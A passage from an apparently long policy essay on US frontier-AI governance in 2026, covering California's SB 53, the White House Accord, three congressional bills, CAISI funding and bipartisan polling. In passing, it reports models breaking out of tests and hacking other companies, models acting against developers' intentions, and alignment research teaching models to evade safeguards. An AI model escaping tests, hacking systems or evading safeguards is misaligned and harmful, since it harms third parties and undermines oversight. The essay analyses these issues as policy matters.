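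The evidence on compliance is thinner. In September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*) reports this as the group's allegation, not as a finding by the attorney general or a court. The published framework at least let outsiders compare the company's conduct with its promise. But only the attorney general can sue, so an accurate complaint from a watchdog may not lead to enforcement.

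In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) conclude that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to build its capacity for outside assessment. Their criticism carries some weight because they support the law's general approach, and some of them worked on the report that inspired it. Ball was one of their advisers.

### Three objections

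The revenue threshold answers part of the objection that disclosure burdens companies, because it exempts smaller developers from most of the work. Both state laws also let companies include the required information in the model documentation they already publish. The California and New York laws are so similar that one framework could probably satisfy both, and a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will normally meet California's 15-day deadline. The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as large and 0.01% for a company with revenue of $10 billion, which could face a maximum fine of $300 million in the EU. The American laws are therefore easier to defend against the charge that they are too costly than against the charge that a company could afford to ignore them.

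Another objection is that disclosure reveals secrets to competitors or attackers. Ball and Kokotajlo would have a developer disclose that a model has a capability but not how the developer achieved it. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security information if they explain the redaction and keep the original for five years. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests giving different recipients different amounts of detail and removing the developer's name from reports that could damage its reputation. These measures deal with most of the problem, but a rival can still benefit from learning that a capability is achievable. Greater protection for such information makes a law less useful to people who want the public to see what is coming.

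The third objection is that disclosure takes the place of real limits. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions", whereas SB 1047 would have required audits and prohibited some releases. That slightly understates SB 53, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. But a developer can change its framework and wait up to 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It also has an incentive to promise little, because a framework with fewer commitments is easier to comply with.

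Supporters answer that disclosure produces evidence for stricter rules later. The Hugging Face case gives them some support, because it led even OpenAI to ask for stricter rules. But SB 53 did not require a report in that case, so the law deserves little credit for the disclosure.

### Whether transparency is the easiest measure to agree on

Wiener's two bills are the most direct evidence for Ball and Kokotajlo's prediction, because the same governor vetoed the bill with strict limits and signed the one based on disclosure. The comparison is imperfect, since a year passed between the two decisions and the working group published its recommendations in that time. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records a Senate vote of 37 to 0. That vote is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Assembly added the disclosure requirements afterwards,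 according to the California Legislature's floor analysis.

Companies resisted disclosure too. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying weakened SB 53, and Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, describes similar pressure in New York. In both states, legislators reached agreement partly by removing audit requirements that would have made the disclosures easier to check. People agree much more readily that developers should disclose more than they do on rules for checking whether the disclosures are true.

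The prediction is less accurate between countries. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and legal scholars. It found strong overlap in concern that users lack enough information about AI systems, but only weak overlap on information disclosure as a way to govern AI. Overlap was moderate on model evaluations, outside audits, and licensing or registration.

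For the United States, the study relied mostly on executive-branch documents, which supplied 161 of the 189 passages. Much of that material came from the order that Trump revoked. The researchers discussed their classifications but did not formally measure how consistent they were. A weak rating could mean that the two countries emphasized different things, not that either opposed disclosure.

Siddiqui and colleagues also found that the same words could refer to different aims. Documents from both countries support evaluating models before release. The American documents emphasize whether a model would make it easier to build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A Chinese benchmark included hazardous chemicals, but under "content security", a category that also covered gambling and pornography. On outside audits, American companies promised independent evaluation, while the Chinese company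 Alibaba recommended in a white paper that companies use a neutral third party if they could not do the evaluation themselves.

Officials from both countries could therefore sign a statement supporting testing and outside audits without either country changing what it does. A joint promise to publish "safety information" would have the same weakness unless it specified which results developers must disclose and who may read them.

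## Pre-deployment testing and public research funding

"Testing before release" can refer to any of four policies:

- Companies test their own models voluntarily and decide what to do about the results.
- The law requires companies to test their models and publish what they find.
- Private evaluators or government staff test the models.
- Developers need official approval before they release a model.

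A law can combine these. California's SB 53, for example, requires published risk summaries but lets developers do all the testing themselves. In the second half of 2026, American politicians proposed versions of all four.

### Voluntary tests and the White House Accord

The Trump administration has officially favoured voluntary testing. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

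On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set dates for parts of it. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, lists them:

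- By 31 December 2026, the companies will form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety. They will also announce how they plan to introduce controls, including some to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum standards for those controls in place. Each will also "aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review its compliance.

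The signatories had different reasons for the Accord. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The administration also wanted to avoid too much regulation, a purpose of the task force according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Someone alarmed about AI could welcome the Accord too, because an auditor might discover a danger a company missed.

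But a company could meet all these deadlines and still release a model that its auditor considered dangerous. Axios reporter Zachary Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to make the Accord binding. If it did, the companies would have to decide whether they supported binding audits.

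### The three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three main proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

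| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Private verification organizations | Private verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards and power to block release |
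| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, require developers to set and follow limits on how fast their models' abilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to effectively ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months, which they consider its biggest problem.

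The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June. That draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Charlie Bullock, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), thought the draft's safety framework was the best federal proposal so far, but expected the bill to do more harm than good because of its effect on state laws.

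In July the sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill and narrowed the override. Bullock then called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced." Bullock had approved of the safety framework all along but had objected to what the states would lose in return for it.

### Different reasons for outside evaluators

The July version of the FRONTIER Act required the largest developers to undergo independent audits. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, collects statements from the bill's supporters, who liked it for different reasons. Andrew Freedman of Fathom thinks that no fixed set of rules can keep up with AI but that competing private verifiers could. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the bill as a light-touch law that leaves most of the industry alone. Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now pointed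 to recent cases of models acting against their developers' intentions, and Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment wanted outsiders to see how companies use models internally.

The Republican sponsors had further reasons. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says the bill would give developers clear rules and keep the United States ahead in AI. Scott Franklin liked that it covered only a handful of companies.

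Trahan's office chose to quote people who praised the bill, but several of them still wanted changes. The coalition also proved fragile. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the July version, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised one, perhaps partly because it leaves stronger state laws in force. Trahan says the two are still talking.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a November press release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, gives the sponsors' reasons for the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs, a Democrat, says that no industry should police itself, and mentions models that broke out of tests and hacked other companies. Celeste Maloy, the Republican, wants companies to show that they have "done their homework" and wants outsiders to check it. Her statement mentions neither hacking nor catastrophe. Her reasoning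 would apply equally well to a bill on bridge inspections, which may help her explain her support to other Republicans.

Some supporters of mandatory tests do share a reason. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and groups as varied as the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits. They all endorsed the claim that the most advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They also complained that companies had released products that endanger users, a concern that may well matter more to a consumer group.

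Senator Schiff, who sponsored the MONITOR Act, also argues from the risk of catastrophe. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) recalls years of warnings about an existential threat and says that Congress failed when it let social media companies regulate themselves. People with commercial reasons have supported licensing too. OpenAI advocated it in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but CSIS thinks a consensus is now emerging around the milder requirement that developers publish safety frameworks.

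### Why agreement narrows as tests gain consequences

Two people can agree about what a test showed and still disagree about whether to block the model. Suppose a test result is twice as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one. It would raise the alarmed party's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 33%, and the sceptic's from 2% to about 4%. If release is worthwhile only when that chance is below 9.1%, as in the earlier example, the alarmed party would want to block the model and the sceptic would want to release it.

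They would disagree about any result that was between about 0.4 and 4.9 times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one. Only stronger evidence would lead them to the same decision. If the law only required the developer to publish the result, both could be satisfied with it, and each could cite the result in the next debate.

Supporters of a binding test also have to agree on what happens when the evidence is unclear. If the government can only block deployment, a company can go ahead unless officials intervene. If the law requires approval, the company must wait until officials are satisfied. The two rules give the same outcome when everyone agrees that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. They differ for models whose danger nobody can establish, which are the ones people disagree about.

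A binding test also gives somebody power; under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The alarmed party may fear that an official will approve every model, while the sceptic may fear that an official will approve none. However, officials may already have some of this power informally. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. A company that dislikes depending on officials' goodwill might prefer a written procedure, even a strict one.

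The three proposals only partly fit the idea that stricter tests get less support. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of them, yet it is the only one with a Republican sponsor. One legislator's support for a draft text is weak evidence either way. The contrast is clearer between the bills and the Accord, which the White House and six leading companies were willing to sign.

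Legislators can also win support for strict tests by making concessions. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and allowed the federal government to block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws. Two days after that report, the groups that signed the ARI letter urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

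### Objections to approval and to tests without it

The usual objection to approval is that it slows innovation by delaying safe models as well as dangerous ones. In the earlier example, even a short delay could make the sceptic judge a test not worthwhile. Christoph Winter and Bullock add in *Radical Optionality* that strict rules could drive development to countries with less oversight. Approval may also favour large firms, which can afford lawyers and a long wait, while a start-up may run out of money. OpenAI's past support for licensing makes it understandable to suspect that large firms support approval for this reason, though it does not show the company's motive.

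Supporters can reply that only a few companies need to be subject to approval. The main duties in the June draft covered only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to ArcaMax, and the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories. This largely answers the objection about start-ups, but not the one about delay.

How long companies wait would depend on how many capable evaluators the government had. The Institute for Security and Technology says that a required assessment is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. An understaffed agency would have to approve models without examining them properly or make their developers wait. The institute thinks that, with so few laboratories to test, the government could be faster and more independent than private assessors, who would need to build an industry from scratch. Freedman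 would presumably reply that competition among verifiers makes them adapt faster than an agency can.

Critics on the other side object that tests give false comfort if no one has the power to block a model's release. The public hears that a model passed an outside audit and assumes someone would have stopped it if it had failed. The signatories of the ARI letter make a related point about the companies' voluntary commitments, which they say go only as far as the companies allow.

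One reply is that test results are useful to people other than regulators. An insurer can raise its price, a customer can choose another model, and a court can ask why a company ignored a warning. The SAFE AI Act would strengthen the role of courts by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. But liability applies only after harm has occurred, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

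Approval can also give false comfort. An official licence would probably reassure the public more than a company's own report, even if both relied on the same imperfect test. So this objection is as much a reason to improve the tests as to give regulators more power.

### Money for research

Public research funding avoids most of these disputes because it does not require companies to do anything. It also costs each person very little. Caleb Watney estimates in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that CAISI would need about $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI Action Plan, or about 25 cents per American. Watney, who heads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, sees "essentially no downside" to funding CAISI well, whichever AI future people expect.

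CAISI would need that much but receives less. Watney attributes the shortfall mainly to inertia, competing priorities and low political salience. Almost nobody loses much by paying for a measurement institute, but few voters would notice if Congress failed to fund it. Broad agreement on research funding may therefore not lead to actual funding unless some legislators treat it as a priority.

American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the act's June draft would have given CAISI a statutory basis and authorized funding for it. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, one supporter of the draft also mentions work to secure more money for CAISI in the 2027 budget.

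CAISI shows the advantage of leaving an institute's aims open. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration revoked Biden's main order on AI but kept the institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It probably survived partly because officials who worry about losing control of AI and officials who worry about Chinese competition both need to know what the newest models can do.

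### Which research counts

All the parties can support "AI measurement science", but their disagreement returns when someone has to divide the money. The alarmed party wants research on how to control very capable models, the advocate wants studies of who suffers from discrimination and fraud, and the sceptic wants to know whether models' supposed abilities extend beyond the laboratory. National security officials want tests of whether models can help with hacking and weapons design. An institute that spends its whole budget on one of these priorities will disappoint the other parties.

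Watney's proposals include an observatory that would use large amounts of computing power to test how well models can perform dangerous tasks, a body like the National Transportation Safety Board to investigate AI accidents and near misses, and research that speeds up defences against cyberattacks. None of these focuses on discrimination, so an advocate concerned mainly with discrimination might agree that they are useful and still think the money should go elsewhere.

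People who agree on what research should achieve still change their minds about how to achieve it. Watney says that two or three years ago the consensus in AI safety was to include alignment research in training data so that models would learn what people wanted from them. The emerging view is that developers should leave it out, because it can also teach models to evade the safeguards it describes. A law that reserved money for a particular method could soon fund the wrong one. This is a good reason to let an institute's scientists choose, but they would then decide what counts as important research, and a legislator who dislikes their choices may stop supporting the institute.

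Support for CAISI may also shrink if it gains the power to regulate. A sceptic who would fund CAISI to measure models might oppose the same budget once it could limit how fast the models' abilities grow, as the SAFE AI Act would allow. Companies may be less willing to share information voluntarily with an institute that helps write rules.

### Building capacity before anyone knows what it is for

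Winter and Bullock make the most general argument for spending public money now. They assume that AI could transform society within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows how best to govern it. They also assume that AI will eventually need some governance and that capable institutions take a long time to build. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation in the short term while hiring experts, gathering information and preparing legal powers. They think optimists and pessimists should both want this capacity, even if they may later disagree about how to use it.

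A version of the earlier example shows why. A precaution costs 10 units and prevents a loss of 100. The alarmed party puts the chance of that loss at 20%, and the sceptic puts it at 2%. Without a capable agency, the alarmed party would take the precaution now and lose 10, while the sceptic would do nothing and expect to lose 2. Suppose an agency could reliably recognize a real danger in time for the government to take the precaution only if necessary. The alarmed party would then expect to lose 0.2 × 10 = 2 units, and the sceptic 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. The agency is worth 8 units to the alarmed party and 1.8 to the sceptic, so both would support it if it cost less than 1.8.

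The alarmed party would rely on the agency only if they thought its chance of catching the danger was above about 56%. Otherwise, they would take the precaution immediately. People who are equally worried about AI can therefore disagree about regulation because they disagree about how competent governments are.

Watney compares capacity to a fire extinguisher, which people buy without expecting a fire. He also points out that governments tend to make policy in bursts after a shock. Most of the American biosecurity system, for example, dates from the short period after the anthrax attacks of 2001. If an AI accident has a similar effect, legislators will have to use whatever expertise and draft laws already exist.

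But fewer people accept the argument's assumptions than Winter and Bullock suggest. Someone who thinks markets can handle AI rejects the assumption that it will need governance, and some of the people most alarmed about AI reject the assumption that its benefits will outweigh its risks. Winter and Bullock also say that their measures would cost taxpayers money but hardly burden companies. That is true of hiring scientists, but they also recommend reporting requirements and preparation for mandatory government testing, which would noticeably burden companies.

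Sceptics also have reason to worry that an agency with staff, data and legal powers makes regulation more likely. Congress could reassure them by funding the expertise now and requiring a separate vote before anyone may block a model, though people alarmed about AI would worry that the vote might come too late. The SAFE AI Act would nearly reverse that sequence, letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately while most of the bill's other measures were still 18 months away.

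## Public support across political parties

The SAFE AI Act has only one Republican sponsor, yet most Republican voters say they want the government to require tests of AI systems. Pollsters have found majorities in both parties who support testing, disclosure and even a new federal agency. They have learned much less about why people support these policies, or whether these majorities would last if party leaders began to fight over a particular bill.

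### What pollsters asked

For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefed 1,202 adults on a proposal to regulate AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. It showed them arguments for and against the proposal before asking for their opinion. Each new system would have to pass a test for legal compliance, security and unintended bias before going into general use. The government, or an outside body it has verified, would run the test. Overall, 79% were in favour.

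For *Common Ground 2026* (2026), the same researchers surveyed 2,509 adults in February 2026. This time 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans favoured a test, and nearly as many wanted to let the government audit systems already in use. Both samples came from online panels that people choose to join, and response rates were below 8%, so respondents may differ from other Americans in ways that weighting cannot correct.

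*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey that the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) dates to September 2025. Respondents could choose to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose faster development, but Gallup did not ask which rules they had in mind.

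The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a stronger sampling method than the Maryland surveys because its panel is based on random selection. In June and July 2026, the center asked 1,320 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and only 8% said too much.

| Pollster and date | Position | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
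|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation, summer 2025 | Require tests for AI that makes important decisions | 81% | 63% | 84% |
| Vigers and Lall, September 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | 79% |
| Program for Public Consultation, February 2026 | Create a federal agency to regulate AI | 85% | – | 79% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | The government has done too little | 80% | 61% | 58% |

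The Maryland test is for the kind of AI that worries the advocate, such as a lender's system, so support for it is weak evidence of public views on frontier models. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) is more relevant. In June 2026, 89% of the 1,690 adults surveyed supported making companies publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems, and 89% supported independent review before deployment. Eighty percent would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk.

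Polls by advocacy groups also find large majorities, though groups that want regulation have an interest in the result. Americans for Responsible Innovation found that 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory AI testing, 17% voluntary testing and 12% no testing, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026).

### What voters fear

Annenberg also asked what effect AI would have on various parts of American life over the next ten years. These are the percentages who expected a negative effect:

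| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data security | 74% | 68% | 65% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 56% | 57% |
| Jobs | 66% | 57% | 50% |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 57% | 52% | 45% |
| Environment | 58% | 50% | 37% |
| Competition with China (February–March) | 47% | 36% | 40% |

Democrats are more pessimistic about every item on the list, but all three groups are most pessimistic about privacy, followed by children and jobs. The answers about China are hard to interpret because some people may expect China to overtake the United States, while others may fear a more dangerous rivalry. On that question, 30% were unsure.

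Democrats and Republicans differ more in how much they worry about their own work. Among people with jobs, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans feared losing their job or some of their hours to AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026).

The best evidence on discrimination and corporate power comes from responses to arguments in the 2025 Maryland survey. The argument that AI systems should be tested because they treat racial minorities, older people and women worse than others convinced 77% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats. Another argument for testing, that companies use AI to exploit their customers, for example by wrongly rejecting health insurance claims, convinced 85% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats.

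In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans wanted Congress to address loss of control over AI, according to Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026).

Republican and Democratic voters seem to share many fears, and people's reasons may differ as much within each party as between the parties. The evidence for this is indirect, because Annenberg asked what people expected AI to do without linking their answers to a particular rule, and someone who finds an argument convincing may still support a policy for another reason. The polls show shared support for tests and disclosure, but they do not measure how many supporters have the same reason.

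Existing laws also match these fears poorly. California's and New York's laws on frontier models deal mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and offer little to a voter who wants AI regulated to protect children or jobs.

Beliefs about the economy may be easier for politicians to exploit. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues that asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who would win and lose from AI. Many thought it would harm consumers and replace workers. These beliefs were already correlated with people's politics, and people who held them were more likely to support policies that delay job losses.

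### How firm the support is

People tend to accept arguments that sound reasonable, including arguments that conflict. In the 2025 Maryland survey, 83% found the first argument for testing convincing and 60% found the first argument against it convincing, so at least 43% found both convincing. The arguments in favour still did better in every pair, and respondents heard the opposing case before giving their final answer.

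Agreement between the parties is also common in surveys of this kind. *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), from the same researchers, lists 106 policies on which majorities of both parties agreed nationally. The researchers chose most of them because earlier surveys had found such agreement. AI testing is popular, but Congress has not passed many popular measures.

Small changes in wording can make support differ between the parties. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported mandatory safety tests before release. In the same poll, 76% of Democrats but 64% of Republicans supported a "formal review process", according to the Miami Herald.

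The effect is larger for international rules. In the February 2026 Maryland survey, 78% of Republicans favoured working with other countries on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI. In May, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. About six in ten Republicans chose independence, while about six in ten Democrats chose coordination. A Republican could consistently give both answers, because a treaty may sound acceptable until someone offers national independence as the alternative.

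Most voters still support AI regulation when a survey question mentions China. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were less favourable than Democrats, but more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. The public does care about the competition. In a June survey of 3,488 adults by the Pew Research Center (2026), only 22% said that it was not too important or not at all important for the United States to lead the world in AI.

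Willingness to accept trade-offs is harder to measure in a poll. The 2025 Maryland survey included an argument that testing would slow innovation and that businesses would pass the expense on to customers, and most respondents still favoured the test. But they did not have to say whether they would accept a particular price rise, or a delay to a useful medical product, in exchange for testing.

The AI Policy Institute's forced-choice questions suggest that voters prefer a middle course. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. They also preferred a temporary ban to no rules by 63% to 17%. Disclosure might similarly win in a legislature divided between licensing and no law. However, the institute wrote the options, and describing the standards or the ban differently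 could have changed the margins.

Voters agree much less about who should regulate. An earlier Fox News poll found them split among the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). When Annenberg gave respondents only the federal government and the states to choose from in early 2026, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and a third were unsure.

AI has also been a low priority for most voters. When Ipsos (2026) asked 1,271 adults in May to name the country's most important problem, the leading answers were the economy, threats to democracy, corruption, war and political violence. In Verasight's survey, 56% said they did not know enough to say whether the government or Anthropic could be better trusted to judge a model's safety. AI was a growing concern among Republicans before the November midterms, according to POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), but voters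 can become more concerned about AI and still base their vote on other issues, such as food prices.

AI has low salience in Germany and Italy as well as in the United States. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the three countries in late 2024. They asked about AI's economic effects and the policies people wanted, and measured whether people signed online petitions. Respondents knew little about AI and automation, and many were pessimistic. The researchers also concluded that politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilize people. If so, politicians may gain little by making AI a party issue, but legislators who ignore it may also face little pressure from voters.

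### Party cues and persuasive messages

A party cue is information about where a party or its leaders stand. In experiments on other issues, voters have often moved towards their party leader's position, whatever their earlier views. Cues had less effect when voters learned that lobbyists or donors had influenced the party. Distrust of the AI industry could therefore limit the effect of a campaign against AI rules. In Verasight's survey, 43% of respondents thought the industry's proposals were designed mainly to benefit companies, and only 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public.

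The Maryland question on testing named no party or politician, so it measured opinion without a partisan cue. The timing of the 2025 survey is a rough substitute for such a cue, because the White House had recently published an AI Action Plan that opposed regulation, according to *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Republicans still supported testing by 84% to 16%. But many of them had probably not heard of the plan, and an experiment that told a random subset of respondents about President Trump's opposition would be much better evidence.

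*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws. The institute showed almost 6,200 voters quotations about AI and deliberately withheld the speakers' names. Of those surveyed, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI developers to cultivate moral discernment, 44% with Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man", and 35% with a call by David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, to clear away red tape. Republicans might have reacted differently to the last two quotations if they had known that one came from a Republican senator and the other from the White House.

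Experiments that test messages rather than party cues have had mixed results. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a random subset of 2,142 Americans positive information about AI's environmental effects. This made them more optimistic and less supportive of regulation. An older experiment in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* tested several messages about an arms race. Most had little effect, but one reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%.

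### How agreement broke down in state legislatures

Politicians in both parties also agreed on AI rules at first. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and examined four AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. They identify four things that can trigger a partisan split:

- how people define the problem
- which policy tool they propose
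- which groups take part in the debate
- which existing area of policy they attach the issue to, such as policing or consumer protection

In Idaho, a Republican proposed a law on algorithms that help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. The original bill required proof that the algorithms were free of bias. Opponents denied that racial bias was a problem, so the sponsor dropped the requirement and argued that the public should at least be able to see how the algorithms worked. The legislature then passed the bill unanimously. A trade association for bail insurers helped draft the bill and supported it because its members lose business when judges release defendants without bail.

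A bipartisan coalition can weaken when a law requires more, as happened in Illinois. In 2019 both parties supported a requirement that employers get applicants' consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. Two years later, legislators proposed that some of these employers also report applicants' race. The amendment imposed no penalties, but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

In 2021, Colorado passed a law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms on a party-line vote. Insurance associations and chambers of commerce had testified on one side, and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. The next year, a law restricting facial recognition won some Republican votes, even though it was stricter in some respects. Academics were the largest group of witnesses on that bill, the businesses and agencies that used the technology were divided, and it covered schools as well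 as the police.

The survey results may explain why disclosure was easier to agree on than enforcement. Democrats and Republicans supported mandatory risk assessments at similar rates, but 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation to milder forms of oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also 31 percentage points less likely to support building the government's expertise in AI. This gap is a problem for the argument that everyone should want more public capacity, whatever they think of the risk.

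Jacobson and colleagues call some of the early agreement a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may have accepted a mild rule because it cost businesses little, implicitly approved their use of AI and might prevent something stricter. Democrats may have accepted it because nothing stronger could pass, or as a first step. Similarly, the sceptic hopes a disclosure law will prevent stricter rules and the alarmed party hopes it will lead to them, so they disagree as soon as someone proposes a stricter rule.

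Only 129 of 7,355 legislators responded to the study, and it covered only bills that became law, all of them before ChatGPT made AI a prominent issue. Still, arguments about bias divided legislators in three states but convinced Republican and Democratic voters about equally in the Maryland survey. Lobbyists and party loyalties may have caused part of the division among legislators. The survey's example also mentioned older people and women, so it may have seemed less like a familiar argument about race.

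### Whether the party gap is growing

Whether the partisan gap is growing depends on the question. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to the Pew Research Center (2025). Annenberg found a wide but stable gap over regulation. Between its two surveys in 2026, the share who thought the government had done too little rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans, narrowing the gap from 24 points to 22. Both the overall increase and the change in the gap could be due to chance.

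Opinion on data centres changed much faster, and in the same direction in both parties. In four months, opposition to new ones nearby rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans.

Republican support for testing may have weakened slightly, from 84% in the 2025 Maryland survey to 78% in the one from February 2026, while Democratic support hardly changed. Two surveys are not enough to establish a trend, and majorities of both parties remain in favour.

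Democrats and Republicans have moved apart in their views of AI companies. They viewed them about equally favourably in 2024, but The Washington Times (2026), citing the Axios Harris reputation survey, reports that Democrats have since become much more negative and Republicans more positive. Trust in the government to regulate AI has also become partisan. In 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively, according to Tech Brew (2025). The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats were still the more sceptical party in February 2026, and describes this as a reversal. Trump's return to office is the most likely explanation.

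So far, the parties disagree more about who can be trusted with AI than about whether it needs rules. That disagreement could still affect a bill, because a testing law also gives someone the power to run the tests.

### What a majority says about an overlapping consensus

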